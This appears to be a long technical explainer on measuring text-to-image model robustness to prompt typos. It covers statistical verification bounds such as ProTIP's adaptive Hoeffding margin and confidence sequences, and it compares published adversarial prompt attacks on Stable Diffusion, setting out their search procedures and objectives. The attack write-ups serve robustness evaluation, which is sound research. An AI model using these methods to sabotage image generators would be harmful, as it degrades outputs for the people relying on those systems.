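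## Estimating the success rate over many perturbations

Once every typo has a label, the estimated success rate is the number of harmless perturbations divided by the number of valid ones:

R̂ = harmless / (harmless + harmful)

In Zhang and colleagues' example, 347 of 400 typos were harmless, so R̂ is 0.8675. Another 400 random typos would give a slightly different figure, and the experimenter needs to know how far R̂ could be from the true success rate R. The methods for calculating this assume that the labels are correct and independent. They can't remove the bias from wrong labels or from a shared set of clean images.

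Often the experimenter only needs to know whether R is high enough. Zhang and colleagues express this as a verification target with two numbers, a lower limit *b* and an error rate σ:

Pr(R(*x*) ≥ *b*) ≥ 1 − σ

With *b* = 0.8 and σ = 0.05, a model passes only if the test shows with 95% confidence that its success rate R on this prompt is at least 80%. Because R is a fixed number, the 95% describes the test procedure. If R is below 80%, at most 5% of runs of the procedure may end in a pass. A pass doesn't mean the model has a 95% chance of meeting the target.

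### With a fixed number of perturbations

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of *n* independent values between 0 and 1 is far from its true mean:

Pr(|R̂ − R| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to σ and solving for ε gives the margin of error:

ε = √(ln(2/σ) / (2*n*))

For 400 typos and σ = 0.05, ln(40) is 3.689. Dividing by 800 and taking the square root gives a margin of 0.068, so the interval runs from 79.96% to 93.5%. The lower limit falls just short of a target of 80%. But the target concerns only the lower limit, so the experimenter could assign the whole 5% to that side. This replaces the 2 inside the logarithm with a 1 and raises the lower limit to 80.6%, which meets the target. The experimenter has to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided margin before seeing the result. ProTIP uses a two-sided margin, so the comparisons below do too.

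Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it has to hold for any values between 0 and 1, including the most variable case, an even split between zeros and ones. Labels that are 87% harmless vary much less, and the *Clopper-Pearson interval*, usually called the exact binomial interval, accounts for this. Its lower limit is the success rate at which 347 or more harmless typos out of 400 would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which 347 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. For 347 of 400, the interval is 83.0% to 89.9%, about half as wide as Hoeffding's, so the same data now pass the target comfortably.

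Even the exact interval is slightly too wide. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, explains that *n* perturbations can give only *n* + 1 different counts, so the interval can't have exactly 95% coverage for every success rate. He removes the excess width by adding a random number to the calculation. But two people with the same 347 harmless typos could then report different limits, so the non-randomized interval seems better for a published robustness figure.

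### Why the experimenter can't stop at a good result

Both intervals require the experimenter to choose *n* in advance. An experimenter who instead checks the interval as the labels come in, and stops once the lower limit reaches the target, gives a weak model several chances to pass by luck.

Suppose a model has a true success rate of 79%, so it should not pass a target of 80%. The experimenter checks a one-sided exact 95% confidence interval after 14, 22 and 30 typos.

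| Typos so far | Harmless typos needed to pass | Chance that the 79% model has passed by now |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 3.7% |
| 22 | 21 | 5.8% |
| 30 | 28 | 7.0% |

Each check has an error rate below 5%, but the chance of at least one error exceeds 5% by the second check and keeps growing with each one after that. Repeated looks at the images caused the same problem in the staged test for a single typo.

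In *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems* (2016), Zhao, Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 random walks and compared them with the bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives at a 5% error rate. About 25% of the walks crossed the bound at some point in the first 100,000 steps. With unlimited time, a walk is certain to cross it.

A fixed sample size is also a problem when the test is inconclusive. Voráček points out that the experimenter has by then used up the permitted error rate and can't simply draw more samples and test again.

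### The adaptive inequality

Zhao and colleagues proved a version of Hoeffding's inequality that holds however the experimenter decides when to stop. Let *S*ₙ be the sum of the first *n* labels (1 for harmless, 0 for harmful) minus *n*R, the sum expected from the true rate. They draw a boundary that grows slightly faster than the ordinary one:

*f*(*n*) = √(0.6*n* · ln(log₁.₁ *n* + 1) + *bn*)

In this formula, *b* is a number that sets the error rate, not the verification target. The chance that *S*ₙ *ever* reaches the boundary is at most 12e^(−1.8*b*). ProTIP's margin follows in three steps:

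1. Double the error rate to cover overestimates and underestimates, which gives 24e^(−1.8*b*).
2. Set this equal to σ, so that *b* = ln(24/σ)/1.8.
3. Divide the boundary by *n* to turn a sum into an average.

The result is

ε(σ, *n*) = √( [0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ *n* + 1) + ln(24/σ)/1.8] / *n* )

The first term accounts for repeated checking and grows slowly, from 2.34 at 100 typos to 2.49 at 400. For 400 typos and σ = 0.05, the margin is √((2.494 + 3.430)/400) = 0.122, nearly twice the fixed-sample margin. The interval for 347 of 400 now runs from 74.6% to 98.9%, so this prompt doesn't pass a target of 80%.

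ProTIP tests one typo at a time, updates R̂ and ε, and passes the model as soon as R̂ − ε reaches the target. If R̂ − ε is still below the target when the budget of typos runs out, it returns "fail".

### Some published counts don't fit the formula

Zhang and colleagues report that ProTIP needed only 70 to 100 typos to verify a target of 80% for one prompt. *Probabilistic Robustness Verification on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the conference version of the ProTIP paper, also includes an example that passes after 78 typos. With natural logarithms, the formula does not allow a pass after so few typos.

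To pass a target of 0.80, the margin can be at most 0.20, even if every typo so far is harmless. The second term in the formula is smallest when σ is close to 1, which means almost no confidence at all. At 100 typos, the margin would then still be

√((2.339 + 1.766)/100) = 0.203

It is larger with fewer typos, so no set of labels can pass at any confidence level. The logarithms have to be natural because the theorem's error rate is a power of e, and solving for *b* means taking its natural logarithm.

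With base-10 logarithms, the margin would be smaller and the published counts would be possible. The table gives the number of typos needed to pass an 80% target with each kind of logarithm.

| Confidence | Share of typos labelled harmless | Natural logarithms | Base-10 logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (σ = 0.05) | 100% | 146 | 62 |
| 95% (σ = 0.05) | 86.75% | about 1,325 | about 570 |
| 70% (σ = 0.3) | 100% | 120 | 51 |
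| 70% (σ = 0.3) | 86.75% | about 1,100 | about 470 |

Even 146 typos is an optimistic estimate, because some harmless typos are mistakenly labeled harmful. A prompt that no typo harms would have only about 95% of its typos labeled harmless, so it would need about 262 typos to pass at 95% confidence.

Some evidence suggests that Zhang and colleagues used base-10 logarithms. When they differentiate the margin in the appendix, they get a factor of ln 10, which is correct only for a base-10 logarithm. Their program may still have used natural logarithms, because the experiments ran in Python, where the standard log function is natural. They don't mention the logarithm in the instructions published with their code. Anyone with the code can check by printing the margin for 100 typos at σ = 0.05, which should be 0.240 with natural logarithms and 0.158 with base 10.

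If the program used base 10, Zhao and colleagues' theorem does not support the stated confidence, because it requires a coefficient above 0.55 and switching to base 10 has the same effect as lowering the coefficient from 0.6 to 0.26. The measured success rate of a model whose true rate is exactly 80% would eventually be certain to cross the smaller margin.

The published passes are probably right, because Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative at high success rates. For a model at exactly 80%, the base-10 margin is about four standard errors. Summing upper bounds on the chance of a false pass at every count from 62 to 400 gives less than 3% at σ = 0.05. The base-10 margin may therefore be safe for short runs, but an experimenter who wants a guarantee should use natural logarithms or one of the better methods below.

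### A missing pass is not a failure

ProTIP's "fail" covers two very different situations: the model may miss the target, or there may be too few typos to tell. The example settings published with the code allow 800 samples. After 800 typos at σ = 0.05, the margin is 0.087, so the final estimate has three possible meanings for a target of 80%:

- At 88.7% or above, the model passes.
- At 71.3% or below, the model misses the target.
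- Anywhere in between, the result is undecided.

A model with a true success rate of 85% exceeds the 80% target by five points, but its result would usually be undecided, because detecting a margin that small takes about 2,430 typos. Reporting an undecided result as a failure would be a serious mistake in a report used to choose a model.

The same distinction arises when Zhang and colleagues compare ProTIP with the fixed-sample inequality. With 50 typos, the fixed-sample version returned "fail" for a prompt that ProTIP later passed, and they call that result incorrect. Fifty typos were too few, and the sample can also be too small when ProTIP reaches its own limit. At a perturbation rate of 20%, one of their prompts did not pass, and they take this to reflect a true rate below the target. They had better evidence for that from a separate run with 1,000 typos and many more images per typo.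 The preprint uses the better label for this result, "unverified" instead of "fail".

ProTIP's margin is two-sided, so if R̂ + ε is below the target, the same images show that the model misses it. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, use the same inequality to give both kinds of answer. Their program, Verifair, checks classifiers against rules such as "women must receive job offers at no less than 80% of the rate for men". It keeps sampling until it can answer yes or no. They prove that it will eventually stop except in unusual cases, chiefly when the rule only just holds. For example, if the true ratio is exactly 80%, Verifair may keep sampling forever.

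Bastani and colleagues also set the permitted error rate, σ, at one in ten billion, and Verifair still finished in 697 seconds on a neural network with about 16 million parameters. Extra confidence requires relatively few additional typos because σ appears only inside a logarithm in this formula. For a prompt with only harmless labels, lowering σ from 0.05 to one in ten billion raises the number of typos needed from 146 to 427. Extra precision requires many more, since halving the margin more than quadruples the number needed. Such a small σ is of little use for image prompts, though, because wrong labels cause much more error.

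### Tighter methods that allow repeated checks

A *confidence sequence* gives an interval after every new label, and with 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true rate. The experimenter can therefore check the interval at any time and stop for any reason. ProTIP's R̂ ± ε is a confidence sequence, but its intervals are wide.

Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020) say in *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* that the limits of Zhao and colleagues can be too conservative because they ignore how much the data vary. In one simulation, they ran 3,000 trials with yes-or-no outcomes that had a 1 in 4 chance of yes, and allowed every method an error rate of 5%. Zhao and colleagues' limits never failed, and Kuchibhotla and Zheng's tighter limits failed only 3 times. In their applications, the tighter limits cut the number of samples by about half.

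This is compatible with an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues halved their boundary and the error rate rose above 5%. The errors were worst for outcomes close to an even split, which vary the most. Zhao and colleagues' margin suits those outcomes fairly well but is much too wide for a success rate near 90%.

The exact binomial interval can also form a confidence sequence. Voráček recalculates it only when the sample size doubles, at *n* = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and spends part of the permitted error α at each look:

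α_k = α / (*k*(*k* + 1)), at *n* = 2^*k*

The shares 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so the total error stays within α. The latest interval stays valid until the next look. If the first 32 typos are all harmless, the lower limit at α = 0.05 is 80.1%, so the model passes a target of 80%. With ProTIP's formula, the first 146 typos would all have to be harmless for the model to pass the same target.

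Voráček designed this for a method that tests image classifiers by adding random noise to the input, usually running the classifier 100,000 times per image. An experimenter with a fixed maximum number of typos can use a simpler plan. For example, they could plan to check the results after 50, 100, 200 and 400 typos, calculating a 98.75% exact interval each time, so that the four error rates of 1.25% add up to 5%. If 347 of the 400 typos are harmless at the last check, the interval is 82.0% to 90.7%, which passes.

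Another approach, which Voráček also uses, treats each label as the outcome of a bet. In a simple version for a target of 80%, a score starts at 1. The experimenter multiplies it by 1.125 for each harmless typo and halves it for each harmful one. If the true rate is exactly 80%, the average multiplier is

0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1

The score then does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The chance is even smaller if the true rate is lower. The experimenter can therefore update the score after every typo and pass the model when the score reaches 40. With 347 harmless typos and 53 harmful ones, the score is about 62.

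Under this rule, the score tends to grow only if more than about 85.5% of the typos are harmless, so a model with a success rate of 83% meets the target but would usually never pass. Smaller stakes solve this problem but make very robust models take longer to pass. The experimenter can adjust the stakes during the run, provided they set each stake before seeing the next label.

### What a pass costs in images

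The staged test for one typo needs 45 to 61 images on average, half of them from the clean prompt. If the experimenter reuses a set of clean images, each harmless typo needs about 23 new images and each harmful one about 30. The table applies these figures to a target of 80%, with a 2.5% chance of a false pass for every method.

| Method | When the experimenter may check | Typos needed if all are harmless | Typos needed if 86.75% are harmless | Images in the 86.75% case |
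|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Once | 47 | 405 | 9,500 |
| Exact binomial | Once | 17 | about 140 | 3,300 |
| Adaptive Hoeffding (ProTIP) | After every typo | 146 | about 1,325 | 31,000 |
| Exact binomial, doubling | At 2, 4, 8, ... | 32 | 512 | 12,000 |
| Exact binomial, four looks | At 50, 100, 200 and 400 | 50 | 400 | 9,400 |
| Betting score | After every typo | 32 | about 360 | 8,500 |

If one image takes two seconds, ProTIP's formula needs about 17 hours for this prompt, while the betting score needs under five hours. The shared clean set would add perhaps 600 images, or 20 minutes, to each total, and generating a new clean set for every typo would double both times. Using the betting score instead of ProTIP's formula saves more time here than stopping early within each typo's test.

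The single exact interval appears to need the fewest typos, but the experimenter would have to know in advance that about 140 are enough. If they guess too low, the result is undecided and they can't extend the run. The four-look plan is probably the best choice for most measurements because it needs only a standard statistics program and gives an interval as well as a verdict. The betting score is better for testing against a simple pass mark when generating images takes a lot of compute.

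Every method needs many images when the true success rate is close to the target. For a model with a true success rate of 82%, even a betting score with the best fixed stakes would need about 2,900 typos to establish that the model meets a target of 80%. That is nearly 70,000 images, or about 38 hours at two seconds each, for one prompt at one perturbation rate. An experimenter who can't generate that many should set a limit in advance and accept that some prompts will remain undecided.

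## Searching for damaging perturbations

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. If one in 1,000 typos ruins a prompt's images, 400 random typos have a 67% chance of including no harmful ones. A search uses the result of each attempt to choose the next, so it usually finds a harmful typo with far fewer images. It tests resistance to attackers and also gives developers failures to study. The usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of prompts that the search breaks.

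### Why the attack success rate can't give the success rate

If a prompt has 2,400 equally likely typos and 2,280 of them are harmless, its success rate is 95%. But if a search finds any one of the other 120, the prompt counts as broken, just like a prompt that every typo ruins.

The table shows three invented sets of ten prompts. It assumes that the search always finds a harmful typo if there is one.

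| Ten prompts | Average success rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of typos are harmless for every prompt | 95% | 100% |
| 40% of typos are harmless for every prompt | 40% | 100% |
| All typos are harmless for nine prompts, and half are for the tenth | 95% | 10% |

The average success rate can't be calculated from the attack success rate, even when the number of typos the search tried is known. If a search only drew *m* random typos, its chance of breaking a prompt with success rate R would be 1 − R^*m*, which is 64% for R = 95% and 20 typos. But the attack success rate would also be 64% if 64% of the prompts failed under every typo and the rest under none, and the average success rate would then be only 36%. A guided search makes the conversion even harder, because its attempts are much more likely to do harm than random ones, by an unknown factor.

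When a search finds no harmful typos, the prompt may have none, or the search may have missed them. So if the verdicts on individual typos are right, the attack success rate is a lower bound on the share of prompts that have a harmful typo.

### One word at a time

The search that Gao and colleagues built needs only the finished images, not the model's internal workings. For the dog prompt, it would go like this:

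1. Generate 15 images from the original prompt.
2. Delete one word, generate 15 images from the shortened prompt, and measure how much they differ from the original set. Do this for each of the 12 words.
3. Rank the words by the size of the difference. "Dog" might come first and "the" last.
4. Make five different misspellings of the top word, and generate 15 images for each.
5. Keep the misspelling that changes the images most.
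6. Move on to the next word in the ranking, with the first misspelling still in place. Stop when the change is large enough or the limit on edits is reached.

The deletions take one trial prompt per word, and each attacked word takes five more. Breaking the dog prompt with two misspelt words would therefore take 22 trial prompts, or 330 images plus the original 15. Estimating the success rate from 400 random typos takes about 9,500 images.

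This kind of search is called *greedy* because it makes the best choice at each step and never goes back. It can miss harmful typos. There are 184 ways to make a single edit to "dog", and the search tries only five misspellings. Two typos might do harm only in combination, so neither looks promising when the search tries it alone. Deleting a word is also an imperfect guide to the effect of misspelling it. Without "red", the model can draw the ball in any colour, but with "rad" it may still draw a red ball.

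### Measuring the change

Steps 2 and 5 require a number for how much two sets of images differ. Gao and colleagues tried four such objectives.

The *maximum mean discrepancy* compares the similarity of images within each set with the similarity between the sets. If *k* measures the similarity of two images, *y* stands for images from the original prompt and *y*′ for images from the perturbed one, then

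MMD² = E *k*(*y*₁, *y*₂) + E *k*(*y*₁′, *y*₂′) − 2 E *k*(*y*, *y*′)

Suppose pairs of clean images have an average similarity of 0.80, pairs of perturbed images 0.78, and mixed pairs 0.65. The result is 0.80 + 0.78 − 2 × 0.65 = 0.28. If the typo had no effect, mixed pairs would be as similar as the others and the result would be about zero.

Two of the objectives are versions of the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares how probable the same image is under each prompt:

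KL = E log( p(*y*′ | *c*′) / p(*y*′ | *c*) )

The average runs over images generated from the perturbed prompt *c*′. It is large when *c*′ often produces images that the original prompt *c* would rarely produce. A diffusion model doesn't directly give the probability of a finished image, so using this objective requires approximating that probability.

The fourth objective is a *two-sample statistic*. Like *z* in the test for a single typo, it measures the difference between two sets of images relative to the random variation within each set. A modest difference therefore counts for more when the images from each prompt are similar to one another.

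All four objectives reward any change in the images, including an improvement, so the team checked the results with CLIP scores and human raters.

### What the search found

Gao and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion with 100 prompts from each of four sources. For typos on the prompts written by ChatGPT, with the two-sample statistic as the objective, the average results were:

| Measure | Result |
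|---|---|
| CLIP score, original prompts | 27.61 |
| CLIP score, attacked prompts | 23.21 |
| Character edits per prompt | 2.92 |
| Trial prompts per search | 19.43 |
| Successful attacks, according to human raters | 84.34% |

Three character edits lowered the average score by 4.4 points. With 15 images per typo and a standard deviation of 2, chance variation when picking the most damaging of five typos would explain only about 0.6 points of this drop.

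The human figure needs more care. The raters compared the images from the original and attacked prompts, and the team left out prompts for which the attacked images were clearly better:

success = prompts with worse images / (all prompts − prompts with clearly better images)

If the raters gave one verdict for each of the 100 prompts, 84.34% must be 70 out of 83. The attack would then have made the images worse for 70 prompts, clearly better for 17, and neither for the other 13. Its success rate over all 100 prompts would be 70%.

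Leaving out the improvements makes the search look more effective than it was and hides how often raters prefer one set of images by chance. Suppose raters compared two sets of images for each of 100 prompts, with both sets generated from the same unchanged prompt. If they preferred the first set for 15 prompts, the second for 15, and neither for 70, the formula would give an attack success rate of 15/85, or 18%, without any attack. A study that uses human ratings should include such a control and publish all three counts.

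Gao and colleagues also examined attacks on the text encoder alone, which could have shown how much of the damage begins there. However, their paper is inconsistent about whether these attacks gave the steepest or the flattest slope in their analysis, so the result can't support a conclusion either way.

### Using gradients to choose words

Wei and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has full access to the model's parameters and architecture, as anyone does with an open model. Besides comparing finished images, the attacker can then calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output.

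*Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a gradient-based method called Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models (ATM). The prompts were based on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each class had a short prompt of the form "A photo of a silver salmon", and ChatGPT wrote a longer description.

Gradients need a quantity that can change smoothly, but a prompt contains either "peak" or "peafowl" and nothing in between. ATM gets around this by learning a weight for every word in the vocabulary at each position it may change. During the search, the model receives a mixture of word vectors that is close to the vector of one word but can still shift gradually towards another. The search then works as follows:

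1. Sample a prompt from the current weights, but keep the name of the class.
2. Generate an image and have a CLIP classifier score it for each of the 1,000 classes.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the score of the right class relative to the best wrong one.
4. Repeat this 100 times, then sample 100 candidate prompts from the final weights.
5. Generate an image from each candidate, and keep the candidates whose images the classifier assigns to a wrong class.

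The quantity that the search minimises in step 3 is

loss = max(0, *h*_right − *h*_best wrong + κ)

where *h* is the classifier's score and κ is a margin that the wrong class should win by. Two further terms favour prompts that read fluently and stay similar to the original.

ATM succeeded for 91.1% of the short prompts and 81.2% of the long ones. Random changes succeeded for 79.2% and 41.4%, so ATM's search added only about 12 percentage points on short prompts.

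The success criterion is also lenient. ImageNet contains many similar animals, and an image counts as a success even if the classifier assigns it to a closely related species. The classifier also makes mistakes. If it misclassified 2% of images from a harmless prompt, 100 candidates would include at least one apparent success 87% of the time. If a single candidate is enough to count a class as broken, part of the 91.1% could be false alarms. The published results don't include the rate for clean prompts, which would show how large that part is.

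### Are these still perturbations?

ATM changes whole words, and most of its printed examples change the meaning:

| Original | Attack |
|---|---|
| A photo of a silver salmon | A photo of a silver salmon and a feather |
| A photo of a bat | A photo of a bat and a ball |
| A large, upholstered couch of furniture… | A large, upholstered couch of weapons… |
| A type of footwear with a thick, rigid sole… | A type of camouflage with a long, rigid beak… |

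Nobody would type "camouflage" for "footwear" by accident, and a reader would expect the two words to produce different pictures. Gao and colleagues left word swaps out of their main experiments for this reason. Some of ATM's results are still real failures, because a prompt for a salmon and a feather should produce a picture that includes a salmon. These failures show that the model has trouble drawing two things together, not that it is sensitive to harmless changes in the text.

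The limits on the search strongly affect the result. Du and colleagues repeated the attack on long prompts with and without its two constraint terms. Similarity here is the cosine between CLIP's vectors for the original and attacked prompts.

| Restraint | Attack success rate | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 0.37 |
| Similarity term only | 89.8% | 0.51 |
| Fluency term only | 81.7% | 0.79 |
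| Both | 81.2% | 0.84 |

Anyone can therefore raise the attack success rate by allowing the prompt to change more. The rate also varied with the number of search steps. It rose from 68.7% with 50 steps to 81.2% with 100, then fell to 67.2% with 150. The preprint of *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* also reports a rate of 76.5% with a different sampler (the procedure that removes the noise step by step).

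The failures were useful for studying how the model works. For "a silver salmon and a feather", Stable Diffusion drew a feather in the shape of a salmon. To find out why, Du and colleagues started generating a picture of a salmon, then switched the prompt to "a photo of a feather" after about eight steps. The result looked much like the original failure. When they switched to "a photo of a magician" instead, no magician appeared. The early steps seem to fix the rough outline, and the two objects merge if the same outline suits both. The evidence is a set of selected examples, but tests with random typos would be unlikely to have prompted the question.

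### Attacking only the text encoder

Generating images is the slowest part of a search, and some attacks avoid it completely. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, added a five-character string to the end of a prompt. They chose the string that made the text encoder's vector for the new prompt as different as possible from the original:

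minimise cos(*T*(*x*), *T*(*x*′))

Their most effective version was a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best strings from each round and changes them at random to make the next. It ran for 50 rounds with 20 candidates each, or about 1,000 candidates in total. The search needs no images because it only runs the text encoder.

The team tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 20 prompts, with 10 images for each. The strings found by the search lowered the average CLIP score (on a 0 to 100 scale) from 27.7 to 20.3. Random five-character strings lowered it only to 27.1, so the damage came from the particular strings and not from having extra characters at the end of the prompt.

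The obvious explanation for why a perturbation works can be wrong. In one case, adding a string beginning with "E$9" to the prompt "a black bicycle against a brick wall" made the model draw something like a robot. The team suspected that "wall" and "E" had combined into WALL-E, the robot from the film. But adding only "E" barely changed the score, from 29.3 for the clean prompt to 29.7, while the full string lowered it to 21.7.

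Zhuang and colleagues also aimed the attack at one object, such as the young man in "a snake and a young man". They had ChatGPT write ten sentences ending with "and a young man", then compared each sentence's vector with and without those words. They attacked only the dimensions that changed in the same direction in all ten cases. The CLIP score for the targeted object fell from 22.9 to 18.6 under this attack, and to 22.3 with random strings.

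An encoder attack can also try every single-character edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe all of these edits with one operation. They place a blank before, between and after the characters, then replace the character or blank at one position. Replacing a blank with a character gives an insertion, replacing a character with a blank gives a deletion, and replacing one character with another gives a substitution. Checking all of these edits to the dog prompt takes little time on an encoder because it doesn't require generating images.

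In *CAHS-Attack*, Xia, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a genetic algorithm to change three characters within the prompt, then a tree search to find three more to add at the end. They used the same cosine similarity objective as Zhuang and colleagues. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average CLIP score fell from 27.9 to 14.9 for ImageNet's short prompts and from 31.8 to 25.3 for the long ones.

The changes within the prompt caused most of the drop in score. On short prompts, they alone lowered it to 16.3, while the added characters alone lowered it to 25.9. Short prompts are easy to damage this way because they can depend on a single short word, such as "ant" in "A photo of an ant". ATM protects the class name, but the search Xia and colleagues describe doesn't, so it could replace all three letters of "ant". No reader could then tell what the prompt meant, so a wrong image wouldn't be evidence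 that the model lacks robustness.

Xia and colleagues call their method a black-box attack, but it requires the vectors from the generator's text encoder. Those vectors are available for Stable Diffusion because its text encoder, CLIP, is public. Against a commercial generator with a private encoder, an attacker would have to search on a substitute and hope that the perturbations found also work on the target.

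These attacks minimise the same kind of similarity that ProTIP's filter requires to be high. After the attack by Xia and colleagues, similarity averaged 0.185 on short prompts, which any sensible threshold would reject. Human readers would have to judge whether those prompts show that the encoder is weak or are simply unreadable, because CLIP can't tell which.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

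ATM's 91.1% and the 84.34% from Gao and colleagues' typo search are barely comparable, so the higher figure does not show that ATM is the stronger attack.

| | Gao and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Zhuang and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed edits | Misspellings | New or replaced words; class name stays | One added five-character string | Three changed and three added characters |
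| Access | Finished images | Whole model, with gradients | Text encoder | Text encoder |
| Search budget per prompt | 12 to 21 trial prompts on average, 15 images each | 100 steps, then 100 candidates | About 1,000 candidate texts, no images | Candidate texts only, no images |
| Judge | Human raters, CLIP score | CLIP classifier | CLIP score | CLIP score and two other automatic measures |
| Model | Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
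| Prompts | 100 from each of four sources | 1,000 short, 1,000 long | 20 | 1,000 short, 1,000 long |
| Attack success rate | 70% to 86% | 91.1% short, 81.2% long | None reported | None reported |

Researchers can interpret the same similarity score between the original and attacked prompts in opposite ways. Du and colleagues treat a high score as good because it shows that the attack changed little, while Xia and colleagues treat a low score as good because it shows that the attack disturbed the encoder.

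Xia and colleagues also compared their method with the earlier attacks, and the results varied greatly with the choice of prompts. The genetic attack of Zhuang and colleagues had lowered the CLIP score by 7.4 points on its original 20 prompts, but in this comparison it lowered the score by only 2.2 points on short prompts and not at all on long ones. ATM's average score on long prompts was 33.1, higher than the 31.8 for clean prompts, although Du and colleagues had reported that ATM succeeded on 81.2% of long prompts. An image can still match many details of a long prompt after the main object has disappeared, so both results may be right. The discrepancy may also come from differences in how the two teams ran the attack.

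A fair comparison requires the same model, prompts, allowed edits, budget and judge for every attack. It should also include random edits with the same budget, because their baseline can be high, as with the 79.2% that Du and colleagues measured. Evaluators should check that the attacked prompts keep their meaning, or the comparison will favor the attacks that change it most.

Glentis, Tsaknakis and colleagues (2026) compared different attacks on a common benchmark, *RT2I-Bench*. The most effective attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on most of the generators they tested, so damaging prompts are not limited to early Stable Diffusion. However, this figure covers more than typos and doesn't measure how often an ordinary slip does harm. The benchmark also includes 1,439 ready-made prompts that lead to mismatched or attacker-chosen images on a wide range of systems. Running them on a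 new generator takes much less work than a fresh search, but a generator that resists all of them may still fail under a search aimed at its own weaknesses.

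## Comparing model versions and perturbation rates

If a newer version of a model has a success rate of 87% and an older one has 82%, the newer version may be more robust, but the gap could also come from different prompts, different typos or a different judge. To find out how much of the gap comes from the model, the experimenter has to keep everything else the same.

### Holding everything else fixed

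The simplest precaution is to generate the typos once, save the perturbed prompts and use them for every model. If each model gets its own random typos, one may by chance get more typos in words like "dog" and fewer in words like "the". The experimenter should also check once, before generating any images, which typos keep the prompt's meaning, because filtering with each model's own text encoder would give the models different sets of typos.

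Generation settings are harder to match. *Imag-Eval* (Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque, 2026) tested six generators with the settings recommended in each model's documentation. Z-Image Turbo used 9 denoising steps and a guidance scale of 0, while Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) used 50 steps and a guidance scale of 5. The guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. Hardly anyone runs SDXL with Z-Image Turbo's settings, so recommended settings seem fairer for comparing models with different designs. Identical settings make more sense for two versions with the same design.

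A comparison should also test both models on the same number of typos and use the estimated share of harmless typos, not the lower limit. ProTIP stops testing a model when its lower limit reaches the target, so the limits at that point can't rank models. With a target of 80% at 95% confidence, a model with 92% harmless typos passes after about 410 typos, and a model with 86.75% passes after about 1,325. Both then have a lower limit of about 80%, although the first is clearly more robust.

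### Differences prompt by prompt

Some prompts are much more fragile than others, whichever model is used. Subtracting one model's success rate from the other's for each prompt removes most of this variation. In this invented example, two models are tested with the same 100 typos for each of eight prompts.

| Prompt | Old model | New model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 95% | +3 |
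| 2 | 85% | 91% | +6 |
| 3 | 40% | 48% | +8 |
| 4 | 78% | 77% | −1 |
| 5 | 96% | 98% | +2 |
| 6 | 61% | 70% | +9 |
| 7 | 70% | 72% | +2 |
| 8 | 54% | 57% | +3 |
| **Average** | 72% | 76% | +4 |

With *m* prompts, an average difference *d̄* and a standard deviation *s* among the differences, the 95% interval is

*d̄* ± *t* · *s*/√*m*

Here *s* is 3.4 points and *t*, which allows for the small number of prompts, is 2.36. The interval is 4 ± 2.8, or 1.2 to 6.8 points, so the new model is probably more robust on prompts like these.

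If an experimenter ignored the pairing, they would compare two averages of scores that vary across prompts with standard deviations of 18 and 19 points. The interval for the difference would then run from −16 to +24 points, which is too wide to show which average is higher.

Pooling the 800 typos for each model is also a mistake, because the resulting interval doesn't account for how the difference between models varies from prompt to prompt. Here the pooled interval is −0.3 to 8.3 points. With 10,000 typos per prompt, it would shrink to less than half a point on either side, even though the experiment would still cover only eight prompts.

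An interval over prompts also accounts for chance variation in the clean images if each prompt has its own shared set. An unlucky clean set shifts all the labels for its prompt, but the shift differs between prompts, so it increases *s* and widens the interval.

If a few prompts have differences far from the rest, the *bootstrap* is a good alternative to the formula. The experimenter draws *m* prompts at random from the list, allowing repeats and keeping each prompt together with all its typos, then recalculates the average difference. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. With only eight prompts, though, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow.

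### More prompts or more typos

The standard error of the average difference has two sources:

SE = √( (σ_b² + σ_w²/*n*) / *m* )

Here σ_b is how much the true difference varies between prompts, σ_w is the variation from the random choice of typos, and *n* is the number of typos per prompt. Suppose σ_b is 5 points and the two models get different labels for about 20% of typos, which makes σ_w about 45 points. The table compares three ways to divide 14,400 typos among prompts.

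| Prompts | Typos per prompt | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 400 | 0.9 |
| 144 | 100 | 0.6 |
| 360 | 40 | 0.5 |

Adding prompts improves the comparison, but with diminishing returns, and each new prompt needs its own clean images. At 600 clean images per prompt, the first plan needs 21,600 per model and the last needs 216,000, so something like the middle plan is probably a sensible compromise. Verifying a target for one prompt requires many typos for that prompt, so a run designed for verification is usually inefficient for comparing models.

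### When one model's pictures vary less

Even a perfectly paired comparison can favour the model whose scores vary more between seeds, because ProTIP's test measures a drop in the CLIP score relative to that variation. Suppose every harmful typo lowers the average score by 1 point for both models. If the first model's scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the second's have a standard deviation of 1, the test misses 30% of the harmful typos for the first model and about 1% for the second.

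If both models had a true success rate of 70%, the first would have a measured rate of 75.5% and the second 66.8%. The second would appear almost nine points less robust only because its pictures are more consistent, which most users would consider good.

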